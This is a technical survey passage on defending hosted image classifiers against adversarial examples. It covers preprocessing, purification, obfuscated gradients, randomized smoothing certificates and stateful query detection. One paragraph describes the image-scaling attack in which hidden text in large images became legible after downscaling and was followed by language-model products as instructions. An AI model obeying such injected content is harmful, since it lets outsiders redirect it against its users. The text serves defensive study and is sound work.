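JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of smooth and detailed patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the detailed patterns most, because people hardly notice the loss. Compression should therefore remove much of an adversarial perturbation if the perturbation is fine noise, as it usually appears to be. But Kurakin and colleagues point out that this appearance may be misleading, because blurring a perturbation often reveals a large smooth component, which compression mostly preserves.

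Reducing the colour depth means rounding every pixel value to one of a few levels. With 3 bits per colour there are eight levels, about 36 brightness steps apart, so rounding usually removes a change of 4/255. But if the change pushes a value across the midpoint between two levels, the rounded value changes by about 36 steps instead of 4. This happens for about 11% of values if they are spread evenly, so the average change is still about 4. Reduced colour depth therefore gives no protection on average for the linear score used earlier. It helps mainly in flat areas where the values are far from a midpoint, and against perturbations that depend on an exact combination of many values.

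Median filtering replaces each value with the median of its neighbours. Yerkebulan Berdibekov came fourth among the defences in the 2017 contest by applying a 2×2 median filter and averaging the predictions of several adversarially trained networks. In his tests, the filter made almost no difference to an ordinary Inception-v4. Combined with the adversarially trained networks, it resisted even perturbations computed on those networks, although he noted that the perturbations had been computed without the filter.

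Berdibekov found no loss of accuracy on clean images, but the contest images are easy and his filter was small. In the *PuriDefense* experiments by Guo and colleagues, smoothing with a 3×3 window lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.5% to 68.2%.

JPEG compression did poorly against strong transfer attacks. Dong and colleagues' one-step perturbations, made on Inception-v3, fooled a JPEG-based defence on 19.9% of images. Perturbations made on four networks together, using momentum and random resizing, fooled it on 82.5%. Adding their smoothing method raised this by less than a percentage point. They also tested total variation minimisation, which rebuilds the image with fewer abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Its error rate was 18.8% under the one-step attack and 79.8% under the four-network attack without smoothing.

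### Random resizing and padding

Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed making the processing unpredictable in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017). Their defence enlarges a 299×299 image to a random size below 331×331 and places it at a random position in a 331×331 frame, with zeros around it. An image of width $W'$ and height $H'$ has

$$(331-W'+1)\times(331-H'+1)$$

possible positions. That is 484 positions for a 310×310 image and 4 for a 330×330 image. The accuracy of Inception-ResNet-v2 on clean images hardly falls with sizes in this range, according to the team's account in the contest report.

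The defence relies on iterative perturbations being fragile. In one experiment, *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* limited the randomness to four possible positions of a 330×330 image. Iterative perturbations computed for one position transferred much less well to the others, so moving the image by one pixel often made them fail. Resizing it by one pixel also worked. One-step perturbations transferred well between positions, but they failed when the network classifying the randomised image was adversarially trained.

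Xie's team therefore took second place in the contest with an entry that applied the random steps to each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2. The entry made 30 random versions of each image, at sizes from 310 to 330 pixels, and flipped half of them left to right. It then averaged the model's predictions for the 30 versions.

Classifying one random version takes only about 23% more computation than an ordinary prediction, because the larger frame has 23% more pixels. Classifying thirty versions takes about 37 times the computation of an ordinary prediction. In the contest, the entry took only seven times as long as the same network alone, probably because much of the network's own running time was spent loading it.

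### The denoiser that won the contest

TsAIL won the defence track as well as both attack tracks. Its defence used a second network, a denoiser, to predict the perturbation and subtract it from the image. The team trained the denoiser on 20,000 ImageNet photographs, 20 from each class, which they had perturbed using one-step and iterative attacks on many networks. The denoiser is a U-net, which shrinks the image to find larger shapes, enlarges it again, and passes fine detail directly from the shrinking half of the network to the enlarging half.

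The obvious way to train it is to minimise the difference in pixel values between the cleaned image $\hat x$ and the original $x$. TsAIL had better results by comparing how a classifier responds to the two:

$$L=\|f_l(\hat x)-f_l(x)\|_1$$

Here $f_l$ is the output of layer $l$ of the classifier. The team tried the last convolutional layer and the logits for $l$. A third version used the ordinary classification loss, which requires correct labels. In all three versions, training updates only the denoiser, not the classifier's weights.

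The earlier results suggest that a denoiser needs to do more than bring pixel values close to those of the original image. Removing nine-tenths of a 16/255 perturbation would leave 1.6/255, about as much as Carlini and Wagner's attack needed, on average, to make Inception-v3 give an image a randomly chosen label. The remainder would be harmless only if it no longer pointed in a damaging direction, and the classifier's response to the denoised image shows whether it still does.

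The table gives the contest results for defences that process the image, with the unprotected baseline for comparison. The times are medians for a batch of 100 images.

| Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 alone | 77.3% | 1.9% | 17 s |
| Guided denoiser | 95.3% | 11.8% | 51 s |
| Random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% | 126 s |
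| Median filter, several networks | 91.2% | 29.2% | 87 s |
| Random changes, best worst case | 87.2% | 53.6% | 17 s |

The resizing entry used the same network as the baseline, so its 15-point gain came from the random steps and the averaging. The ranking by average accuracy is the reverse of the ranking by worst case. The denoiser was trained on one-step and iterative attacks, so it probably did best against contestants who used similar methods. The entry in the last row, which also used the ensemble-trained network, gave the most useful protection in the contest against a well-chosen attack and took no longer than the baseline.

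### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a diffusion model, a type of network that generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The defence first adds noise to the upload:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result.

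The noise alone wouldn't be enough, so the protection has to come from the denoising. In the earlier linear example, a computed perturbation shifted the score about 518 times as far as a random one of the same size, so noise ten times as large as the perturbation would still have only roughly a fiftieth of the perturbation's effect. The diffusion model has learned what photographs look like, and as it redraws the fine detail it tends to replace both the noise and the perturbation with plausible texture. With more noise it redraws more of the picture, which removes larger perturbations but may also change details that separate similar classes, such as husky and Eskimo dog.

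DiffPure has an advantage over TsAIL's denoiser in that it doesn't need to train on any particular attack, but its main drawback is that it's slow. Each denoising step runs a large network on the whole image, so a purifier that takes 50 steps runs that network 50 times before the classifier starts. Guo and colleagues rate the computation required as "high" for diffusion purification and "low" for JPEG compression, smoothing and random noise, and note that a neural purifier can need more computation than the classifier it protects. A large service may handle millions of images a day and would have to purify them all, since its operators don't know which ones have been attacked.

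### Why blocking the gradient isn't enough

Many of these defences first looked strong because gradient-based attacks failed against them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that such a failure can be weak evidence of robustness. A defence has obfuscated gradients if it prevents the attacker from computing a useful gradient. Perturbations that fool the classifier still exist, but the attack doesn't find them. The adversarially trained Inception-v3 developed this weakness during training, whereas a processing step has it because of its design.

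*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways in which this happens, and the defences above provide an example of each:

- **Shattered gradients.** Part of the defence has no usable derivative. Rounding is an example, because a tiny change in a pixel value usually has no effect on the rounded value, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. This affects both JPEG compression and reduced colour depth.
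- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence changes at random, so a gradient computed for one random version may be wrong for the next. Random resizing does this.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients.** The defence feeds the output of one network pass into another many times. Multiplying so many derivatives can give a gradient that is extremely large or close to zero. Diffusion purification has this structure.

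Attackers have an answer to each. For a step such as JPEG compression, they can use the fact that its output looks much like its input. They run the real step forwards but treat it as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(m(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=m(x)}$$

The approximation is crude, but an iterative attack can correct small errors in later steps, so it only needs a direction that is right on average.

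An attacker can attack a random defence with Expectation Over Transformation, the averaging method used to make the 3D-printed turtle. Averaging the gradients over many random versions of the image leads to a perturbation that works on most of them, so the attacker doesn't need to know which version the server will choose, as Xie's team had assumed. The contest entry averaged 30 predictions, which may have helped such an attacker, because the average varies less than a single prediction.

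*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, all of which claimed, without proof, to resist attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and attacks designed around this effect could get past such defences. The contest report had said that, in practice, attackers who knew about random resizing had not broken it. A year later, Dong and colleagues listed random resizing, JPEG compression and TsAIL's denoiser among the defences that don't withstand an attacker with the weights.

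As with the earlier defences, later evaluations of diffusion purification found less robustness than the first ones did. The later evaluations computed the gradient more carefully and averaged over the random noise. An exact gradient has to pass through every denoising step, which takes more memory as the number of steps grows, so researchers are tempted to approximate the gradient or use a shorter chain.

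It is hard to tell from a test result alone whether a defence is robust or only makes adversarial images hard to find. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) recommends comparing attacks that use the model's gradient with attacks that don't. If the attacks without the gradient succeed more often, the gradient is probably misleading, or "obfuscated", because an attacker with the model's weights can do everything an outsider can. Researchers also check for five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, and often treat a defence that shows none of them as safe. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a mistake, because the signs don't cover every case. It focuses on defences that inject random noise into the network, whose apparent robustness often comes mainly from obfuscated gradients.

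### What survives when the attacker lacks the weights

These results matter less to an operator who keeps the model's weights and processing steps secret. An outsider who computes a perturbation on a public network doesn't have to differentiate through the purifier, but can't adapt the perturbation to it either. The transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues tested five defences in this situation: an adversarially trained network, TsAIL's denoiser, randomised smoothing (which adds noise and comes with a proof of robustness), a trained purifier called NRP, and DiffPure. The table shows success rates for perturbations of up to 16/255 computed on ResNet-50.

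| Attack | Adversarially trained | TsAIL's denoiser | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| One step | 40.0% | 8.8% | 26.8% | 53.1% | 15.8% |
| Momentum | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| Momentum, smoothed | 41.7% | 25.4% | 32.5% | 56.6% | 32.3% |
| DeCoWA | 50.5% | 90.1% | 43.1% | 77.5% | 41.3% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

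TsAIL's denoiser and DiffPure look excellent against plain iterative attacks. The denoiser gives almost no protection against OPS, since an undefended Inception-v3 did about as badly. DiffPure held up better until OPS, which fooled it on about twice as many images as MFI, the next best of the gradient-based and input-transformation attacks. MFI fooled it on 46.5% of images.

The results also suggest that coarser perturbations are more likely to survive purification, because a purifier is less likely to remove them as noise. Smoothing the momentum attack's gradients, which makes its perturbations coarser, hardly helped against the undefended Inception-v3 but raised the success rate against DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%. PI-FGSM, an attack that also produces coarser patterns by spreading part of each change over the surrounding area, reached 38.3%. OPS prepares its image to withstand random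 changes much like DiffPure's, even though the attacker has no access to DiffPure.

The success rates in the table, like most untargeted success rates, include mistakes the network would have made without an attack. The adversarially trained network's error rate was close to 40% for most attacks, including several that fooled Inception-v3 more than twice as often as plain iteration did. Its error rate on unaltered photographs would probably have been nearly as high, since adversarially trained networks of this kind can mislabel more than a third of them.

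Another test on the same 1,000 images supports this reading. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, also resized the images to 224×224, and their Inception-v3 mislabelled 19.5% of them before any attack. In the benchmark, plain iteration had a 17.7% success rate against Inception-v3. The two teams may have used different copies of the network, but much or perhaps nearly all of that 17.7% could be errors the network would make without an attack.

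If we treat the error rate under plain iteration as the error rate with no attack, we can estimate what share of the remaining images OPS fooled. For the adversarially trained network, the share is (60.9 − 39.7) / (100 − 39.7), or about 35%. The same calculation gives 59% for randomised smoothing, 87% for NRP, 88% for DiffPure and 98% for TsAIL's denoiser. By this measure, adversarial training and randomised smoothing resist OPS best, but they also have the highest error rates on ordinary uploads apart from NRP. DiffPure misclassifies far fewer ordinary uploads but fails on most images when the attack is strong.

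An attacker can also drop the limit on how much the pixels may change. Pan and colleagues' attack, IDATA, alters a diffusion model's internal representation of the picture, changing only the smoother components and penalising visible differences. They computed attacks on an image classifier called Mixer-B, then put DiffPure in front of it. DiffPure reduced the success rate of an older attack, based on random resizing, from 100% to 47.6%, but reduced IDATA's only from 96.4% to 89.6%. DiffPure probably changed IDATA's images little because a diffusion model had generated them, so they were already close to what DiffPure's own diffusion model would produce.

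This experiment resembles a service that runs a publicly available classifier behind a secret purifier. The attacker had the classifier's weights and did not account for the purifier, but still fooled the classifier on about nine images in ten.

### Randomising against query attacks

If the processing step always treats an image in the same way, a query attacker can search for an image that fools the step and the classifier together. Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed step can even make this search easier. For a fixed step, their bound on the number of queries grows with the fifth power of the step's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the step can magnify a difference between two images. Halving this constant would therefore make the bound 32 times smaller. Smoothing tends to shrink differences, which makes the attacker's search simpler.

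PuriDefense uses a pool of small purifiers, each trained to turn adversarial images back into the originals. It splits each upload into patches and picks a purifier at random to encode each patch, then combines the results and rebuilds the pixel values. The purifiers differ in architecture, size and the attack used to train them. Each patch goes through only one purifier, so a larger pool doesn't take more time. Tests on a single graphics card confirmed this for pools of up to ten. DISCO, an earlier purifier of the same type, slows down almost in proportion to the number of purifiers run together.

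The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet after attacks with up to 2,500 queries per image. The perturbation budget was 4/255, except for SimBA, which had an L2 budget of 5. "Adversarial training" refers to a separately trained ResNet-50.

| Defence | No attack | Square | SimBA | NES | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 5.2% | 50.8% | 61.2% | 66.0% |
| 3×3 smoothing | 68.2% | 2.3% | 28.2% | 59.4% | 64.4% |
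| DISCO, one fixed purifier | 67.7% | 5.1% | 25.7% | 60.9% | 64.6% |
| Random noise | 64.7% | 60.1% | 58.3% | 63.0% | 65.5% |
| PuriDefense | 66.7% | 59.1% | 61.3% | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Adversarial training | 57.5% | 46.8% | 50.7% | 51.1% | 57.3% |

Both fixed steps left the classifier more vulnerable to SimBA than no defence, as the analysis predicts. Randomness helped because it varies the scores, which misleads the Square attack about which changes to keep. Plain random noise with a standard deviation of about 10/255 does this almost as well as PuriDefense and needs no extra network. On CIFAR-10 the purifiers had a clearer advantage over noise, with accuracy of 84.1% versus 77.1% on clean images and 67.8% versus 60.5% under the Square attack.

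PuriDefense's benefit on ImageNet is also narrow. It raises accuracy by 54 points under the Square attack and about 10 under SimBA, but by less than two under NES and not at all under HopSkipJump, which rarely succeeded within 2,500 queries anyway. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary images by almost ten points. If every mistake mattered equally, PuriDefense would be worth using only when more than about 15% of the images to be labelled came from Square attackers. An operator who mainly wants to keep out a few banned pictures might still accept the lower accuracy.

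The mathematical argument supports the defence less than Guo and colleagues suggest. For attacks like Square, they prove an upper limit on how often the randomness can reverse a comparison between two scores, and the limit rises as the purifiers differ more from one another. They conclude that this ensures robustness, but reversals might happen much less often than the limit allows. The measurements in the table are better evidence.

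Those measurements come from standard attacks that weren't adapted to random processing. An attacker could send each variant several times and average the scores. Ten repeats would reduce the random variation by a factor of about three but require ten times as many queries. The median Square attack on an undefended Inception-v3 at this budget would go from 391 queries to about 3,900, which is over the limit in these tests but cheap at the prices quoted earlier. Random processing makes query attacks slower and more expensive, but whether it stops them depends on how many queries the service allows.

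Guo and colleagues also simulated PuriDefense in front of Google Cloud Vision. They again tested a single image, the photograph of a dog that they had attacked successfully without the defence. With the purifiers in place, the Boundary Attack found no adversarial image that looked similar to the original.

### Attacks on decoding and resizing

The server has to decode and resize an upload even if it has no defence, and an attacker can exploit these steps. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of 4000×3000 pixels to a service that runs Inception-v3, which takes an input of only 89,401 pixels. With nearest-neighbour interpolation, the server copies one original pixel for each pixel in the small image and ignores the rest. The attacker can therefore choose every value that the network receives by changing 0.75% of the photograph's pixels. Simple bilinear interpolation blends the four nearest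 pixels, so the attacker would have to change about 3%.

Researchers described image-scaling attacks in 2019. A person looking at the full photograph sees the original with faint speckle, while the network receives a completely different picture after resizing. The attacker needs only the network's input size and the interpolation method, not gradients, a surrogate model or scores. In 2025 the security company Trail of Bits used the same principle against AI products built on language models, including some from Google. It hid written instructions in large images. The instructions became legible only after the product shrank the images, and the model then followed them.

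A purifier placed after the resizing step can't help, because the small image may be an ordinary photograph. The classifier labels it correctly, but it isn't the picture people see. Averaging over all the original pixels when shrinking the image is a better remedy. In the example, each small pixel would then be the average of about 134 original ones, and changing one of those could move the average by at most 2/255.

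Decoding can cause a similar mismatch. A PNG file may store a transparency value for each pixel. If a web page blends the picture with its background but the server discards the transparency, people and the classifier see different images. An operator can avoid this by flattening transparent images onto the background that viewers will see. Human moderators can check for both problems if the service shows them the original upload beside the small image that the network received.

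## Can a hosted service guarantee that a prediction will not change?

A hosted service can guarantee that a label won't change, but so far only for perturbations much smaller than those in most attack research. The guarantee is a certificate, a proof that no perturbation of one image below a stated size, called the certified radius, changes the classifier's answer. It holds against every attack within that radius, even if the attacker has all the weights. Adversarial training and purification come with no such proof, so a new attack may defeat them.

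It is hard to prove things directly about a large network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the values that a network computes between input and output). A single 35×35 grid in Inception-v3 has more than that. Randomised smoothing avoids this difficulty by proving a guarantee about a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the image, rather than about the network itself.

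### A vote over noisy copies

The service makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all with an ordinary network $f$ and returns the most common label. This procedure approximates a new, smoothed classifier $g$:

$$g(x)=\underset{c}{\arg\max}\ \Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the majority label has a probability of at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 size below

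$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the label that $g$ gives. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$. (The full formula also uses the runner-up's probability. The simplified one assumes that the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, which can only make the radius smaller.)

If an attacker moves the image by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by $\delta$ too, but the cloud is wide enough that most of it still overlaps its old position. All we know about $f$ is that it gives the majority label to at least a share $p$ of the old cloud. In the proof, we must therefore allow for the worst classifier that fits this fact, which is the one that gives that label to the smallest share of the new cloud.

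That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. It withholds the label from the points farthest along the direction of the move, which are the ones that become relatively more common afterwards. The boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the old centre, and the attacker moves the centre towards it by $\|\delta\|_2$. The label's share of the votes falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

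which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Any other classifier keeps at least this many votes. The argument uses nothing about the architecture or training of $f$, so it applies to an Inception network as well as to any other. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

### How large is a radius of 0.64?

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the certified L2 radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. Changing all 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 input by 4/255 gives an L2 size of 8.1, nearly 13 times the radius. If every value changes by the same amount, the certificate covers changes only up to about 0.3/255, less than one brightness step. An attacker could stay within the radius by changing about 26,700 values, a tenth of the image, by one step each, or about 100 values by 16 steps each.

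A guarantee up to 0.64 still rules out some real attacks. Carlini and Wagner's white-box perturbations against an ordinary Inception-v3 were, on average, half this size for the easiest target label. An attacker would have to exceed 0.64 to have any chance against this image, but the change could still be invisible.

Stronger noise gives a larger radius only if the network can still recognise the picture. Covering the full 4/255 with $p=0.9$ would take a $\sigma$ of 6.3, more than six times the difference between black and white. Higher resolution doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise, so the L2 radius can grow with the image's width. But the L2 size of a uniform change grows at the same rate, so the certificate still covers about the same change per pixel value.

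### The number of copies and what they cost

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, since that would mean running the network on every possible noise pattern. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by classifying noisy copies. They use 100 copies to choose a candidate label, then count how often that label comes up in a fresh batch, usually of 100,000. From the count they compute a lower limit on $p$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the limit isn't above one half, the procedure abstains.

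Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that $p$ is 1. If all $n$ copies agree and the error allowance is $\alpha$, the lower limit on $p$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, because a label with a smaller probability would win all $n$ votes with probability less than $\alpha$. The largest radius the service can certify is therefore $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. The table gives this maximum for $\sigma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1\%$, and the radius when 90% of the copies agree.

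| Noisy copies | Radius if all agree | Radius if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 0.63 |

The extra copies help most when the network gives nearly all copies of an image the same label. For an image with 90% agreement, going from 1,000 to 100,000 copies adds only about 0.07 to the radius but takes 100 times the computation.

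Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with a ResNet-50 and 100,000 copies on a 2018 graphics card. At that speed, a service with a million uploads a day would need about 1,270 of these cards running continuously. With 1,000 copies, it would need about 13. Inception-v3 would need about 5 trillion multiply-adds to process 1,000 copies of each upload, compared with 5 billion for an ordinary prediction.

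Fenaux and colleagues say provable defences are often impractical because they need this much computation. That seems right if a service certifies every upload. But the smoothed classifier has its radius around each image whether or not anyone calculates it, so an operator could certify a sample of test images once and then answer users with a much smaller vote. In Cohen and colleagues' test, a vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and gave 65% top-1 accuracy at $\sigma=0.25$.

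Votes over few copies are often too close to call, and the service then abstains. It abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions deliberately, with a perturbation just inside the radius that brings the vote close to a tie. An operator who filters banned pictures would therefore have to hold back or review any image on which the service abstains.

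Newer methods make randomized smoothing more efficient. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses better confidence limits, which raise certified accuracy without extra computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise on a locally linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast as with standard smoothing.

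### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. An ordinary network does badly on this measure because its training images don't contain heavy noise. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images, and reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

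*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) left the classifier unchanged and first passed each copy through a denoiser trained to remove the Gaussian noise. The proof still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as $f$. But certified accuracy at 0.5 was only 33%, which suggests that the denoiser was the weak point.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced it with a public diffusion model and raised the figure to 71.1%, without training anything. In the notation used earlier for diffusion purification, they pick the step $t$ at which the model expects noise as strong, relative to the picture, as the noise in the copies:

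$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}$$

They then scale the noisy copy by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and denoise it in one step. The usual many-step process makes sharper pictures but tends to add false details, sometimes those of a different class. On CIFAR-10, a many-step method that adds no new noise was more accurate than the single step, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy. Diffusion purification doesn't take a vote over noise of known strength, so it has no certificate.

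In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network first to represent a picture the same way at neighbouring noise levels, and then to label noisy pictures directly. This avoids running a separate diffusion model for each noisy copy.

Another approach uses no noise and instead limits how fast the network's scores can change. If the top label's lead over another label can't change by more than $K$ times the L2 distance between two images, then a lead of $m$ can't disappear within a distance of $m/K$. Multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a valid $K$ for any network, but for an ordinary one it is usually far too large to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents a network whose layers all have a bound of 1. Its certificates hold with certainty instead of 99.9% confidence, and they don't require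 thousands of noisy copies of the image.

The table compares certified accuracy at different L2 radii. Lei and colleagues measured all the times, on one graphics card.

| Method | No perturbation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Time per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 67.0% | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 1 min 20 s |
| *Denoised Smoothing*, 2020 | 60.0% | 33.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | not stated | not stated |
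| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | not stated |
| The same with a smaller classifier | 76.2% | 61.0% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 21.2% | 3 min 52 s |
| Lei and colleagues, 10,000 copies | 76.6% | 62.6% | 45.2% | 33.8% | 27.0% | 6 s |
| Lei and colleagues, deeper network, 100,000 copies | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 1 min 41 s |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 41.0% | not stated | 22.4% | not stated | not stated | not stated |

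Each figure in a row comes from the noise level that works best at that radius, so no single smoothed classifier achieves the whole row. Carlini and colleagues needed $\sigma=0.25$ to reach 71.1%. With 10,000 copies, the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is 0.80, so the same system certifies nothing at 1.0. To certify anything at 2.0 they needed $\sigma=1.0$, which reduced accuracy on unperturbed images from 82.8% to 60.0%. An operator has to choose the noise level when setting up the service.

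Lei and colleagues report that their method beats the diffusion-based ones at every radius, but they compared it with their own rerun of Carlini and colleagues' method, which used a smaller and less accurate classifier. The original results are still higher at 0.5 and 1.0. The gain in speed is clearer, at 6 seconds compared with nearly four minutes for the same number of copies and similar or better accuracy. (Most of these tests used only 500 images, so gaps of a few points mean little.)

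The other results from 2026 don't exceed these. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) certifies 32.7% at 1.5, the best among the methods it compares but below Lei and colleagues' 40.0%. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method that runs 9 to 12 times as fast as the leading diffusion-based methods, though those remain more accurate on ImageNet.

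### Using an existing Inception network

An operator could put a denoiser in front of an existing Inception-v3 and certify the combination without changing the network's weights. The method in *Denoised Smoothing* also works for someone who can only send images to the classifier and read its answers. Hu and colleagues' approach isn't an option for an existing Inception-v3 because it requires a network built for the purpose.

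None of these results is for an Inception network, so its certified accuracy is a guess. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) notes that the quality of the classifier largely limits this kind of defence, and the table supports that. The classifier in the rerun is about 7 points less accurate on clean images than the one Carlini and colleagues used (81.35% against 88.6%), and its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 10 points lower. If the trend continues, Inception-v3, with a clean accuracy of about 78%, would have a certified accuracy below 60% at 0.5. Two results are a weak basis for a trend, though, and the denoised pictures might suit an Inception network better or worse than a transformer.

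Some retraining on denoised images would probably help, because they are blurrier than the ordinary photographs the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) tries to correct this mismatch. When Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned a convolutional network on denoised CIFAR-10 images, its certified accuracy rose from 55.7% to 63.8% at a radius of 0.5 and from 26.1% to 36.4% at 1.0.

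The denoiser would account for most of the computation. Carlini and colleagues' diffusion model has 552 million parameters, over 20 times as many as Inception-v3. At the speed of the rerun, a vote over 100 copies would take about 2.3 seconds per upload, and a certificate using 10,000 copies would take nearly four minutes.

### Changes outside the certificate

A certificate gives no information about perturbations larger than its radius. The smoothed classifier may resist them, but only an attack can test that. The transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses perturbations of 16/255, which can have an L2 size of about 24 on a 224×224 image. That is 12 times the largest radius in the table above, so any resistance that randomised smoothing showed in the benchmark was not guaranteed.

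Patches are outside the radius too, so they need a separate kind of certificate. A change of one pixel from black to white has an L2 size of 1.7, and a patch that does this to 1% of a 224×224 image has an L2 size of about 39. *CertMask* (2025), for example, checks whether any square patch covering 1%, 2% or 3% of an ImageNet picture could change the label.

A slight rotation can also exceed the radius, because it changes pixel values across the image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes noise distributions that certify regions of other shapes, but Gaussian noise of equal strength on every pixel value certifies only an L2 ball.

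The radius also applies to the image that receives the noise, which is usually the upload after the server has decoded and resized it. An image-scaling attack makes the resized image show something different from the upload, so the service will certify a label for the wrong picture.

A certified label can be wrong even without an attack. If the network mistakes a husky for an Eskimo dog in nearly every noisy copy, the wrong label gets a large radius. The same can happen with an adversarial example. The server calculates the radius around the upload, since it doesn't have the original photograph. If the original lies within that radius, the perturbation has not changed the label. If it lies farther away, the service may certify the label the attacker wanted.

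## Can the service stop attacks by watching queries and limiting its answers?

Unlike the defences described so far, which treat every upload separately, stateful detection keeps a record of past queries and reacts when new ones are too similar to them. This helps against query attacks because they need many uploads. An operator can also limit how much each answer reveals and how many answers one customer gets. In their designers' tests, the best detectors stopped every standard query attack, but later attacks have beaten several of them. None of these measures affects a perturbation that the attacker finished elsewhere.

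### The trace that a query attack leaves

Query attacks send long runs of nearly identical pictures. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) point out in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that this is hard to avoid, because an estimated gradient is accurate only if the test images are close to the current one. Li and colleagues measured eight attacks on an ImageNet classifier and found that consecutive queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than two randomly chosen photographs.

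*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) breaks such a detector into parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a short description, and a query store keeps the descriptions of recent queries. A similarity test compares each new description with the stored ones and raises an alarm if any stored one is too close. The service then responds, for example by rejecting the query. The table compares three detectors.

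| Part | 2019 detector | Blacklight | PIHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | neural network | hashes of pixel values | perceptual hash |
| Query store | one per account | one for all accounts | one for all accounts |
| Similarity test | average distance to the 50 nearest queries | hashes shared with any one query | distance to the nearest query |
| Response | ban the account | reject the query | reject the query |

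### Banning accounts

Chen and colleagues didn't compare raw pixels, because a slight rotation changes most pixel values in a photograph. They trained a small network, the encoder, to turn each picture into 256 numbers so that similar pictures get similar numbers. Its training loss is

$$L=\|e_i-e_p\|_2^2+\max\big(0,\;m^2-\|e_j-e_n\|_2^2\big)$$

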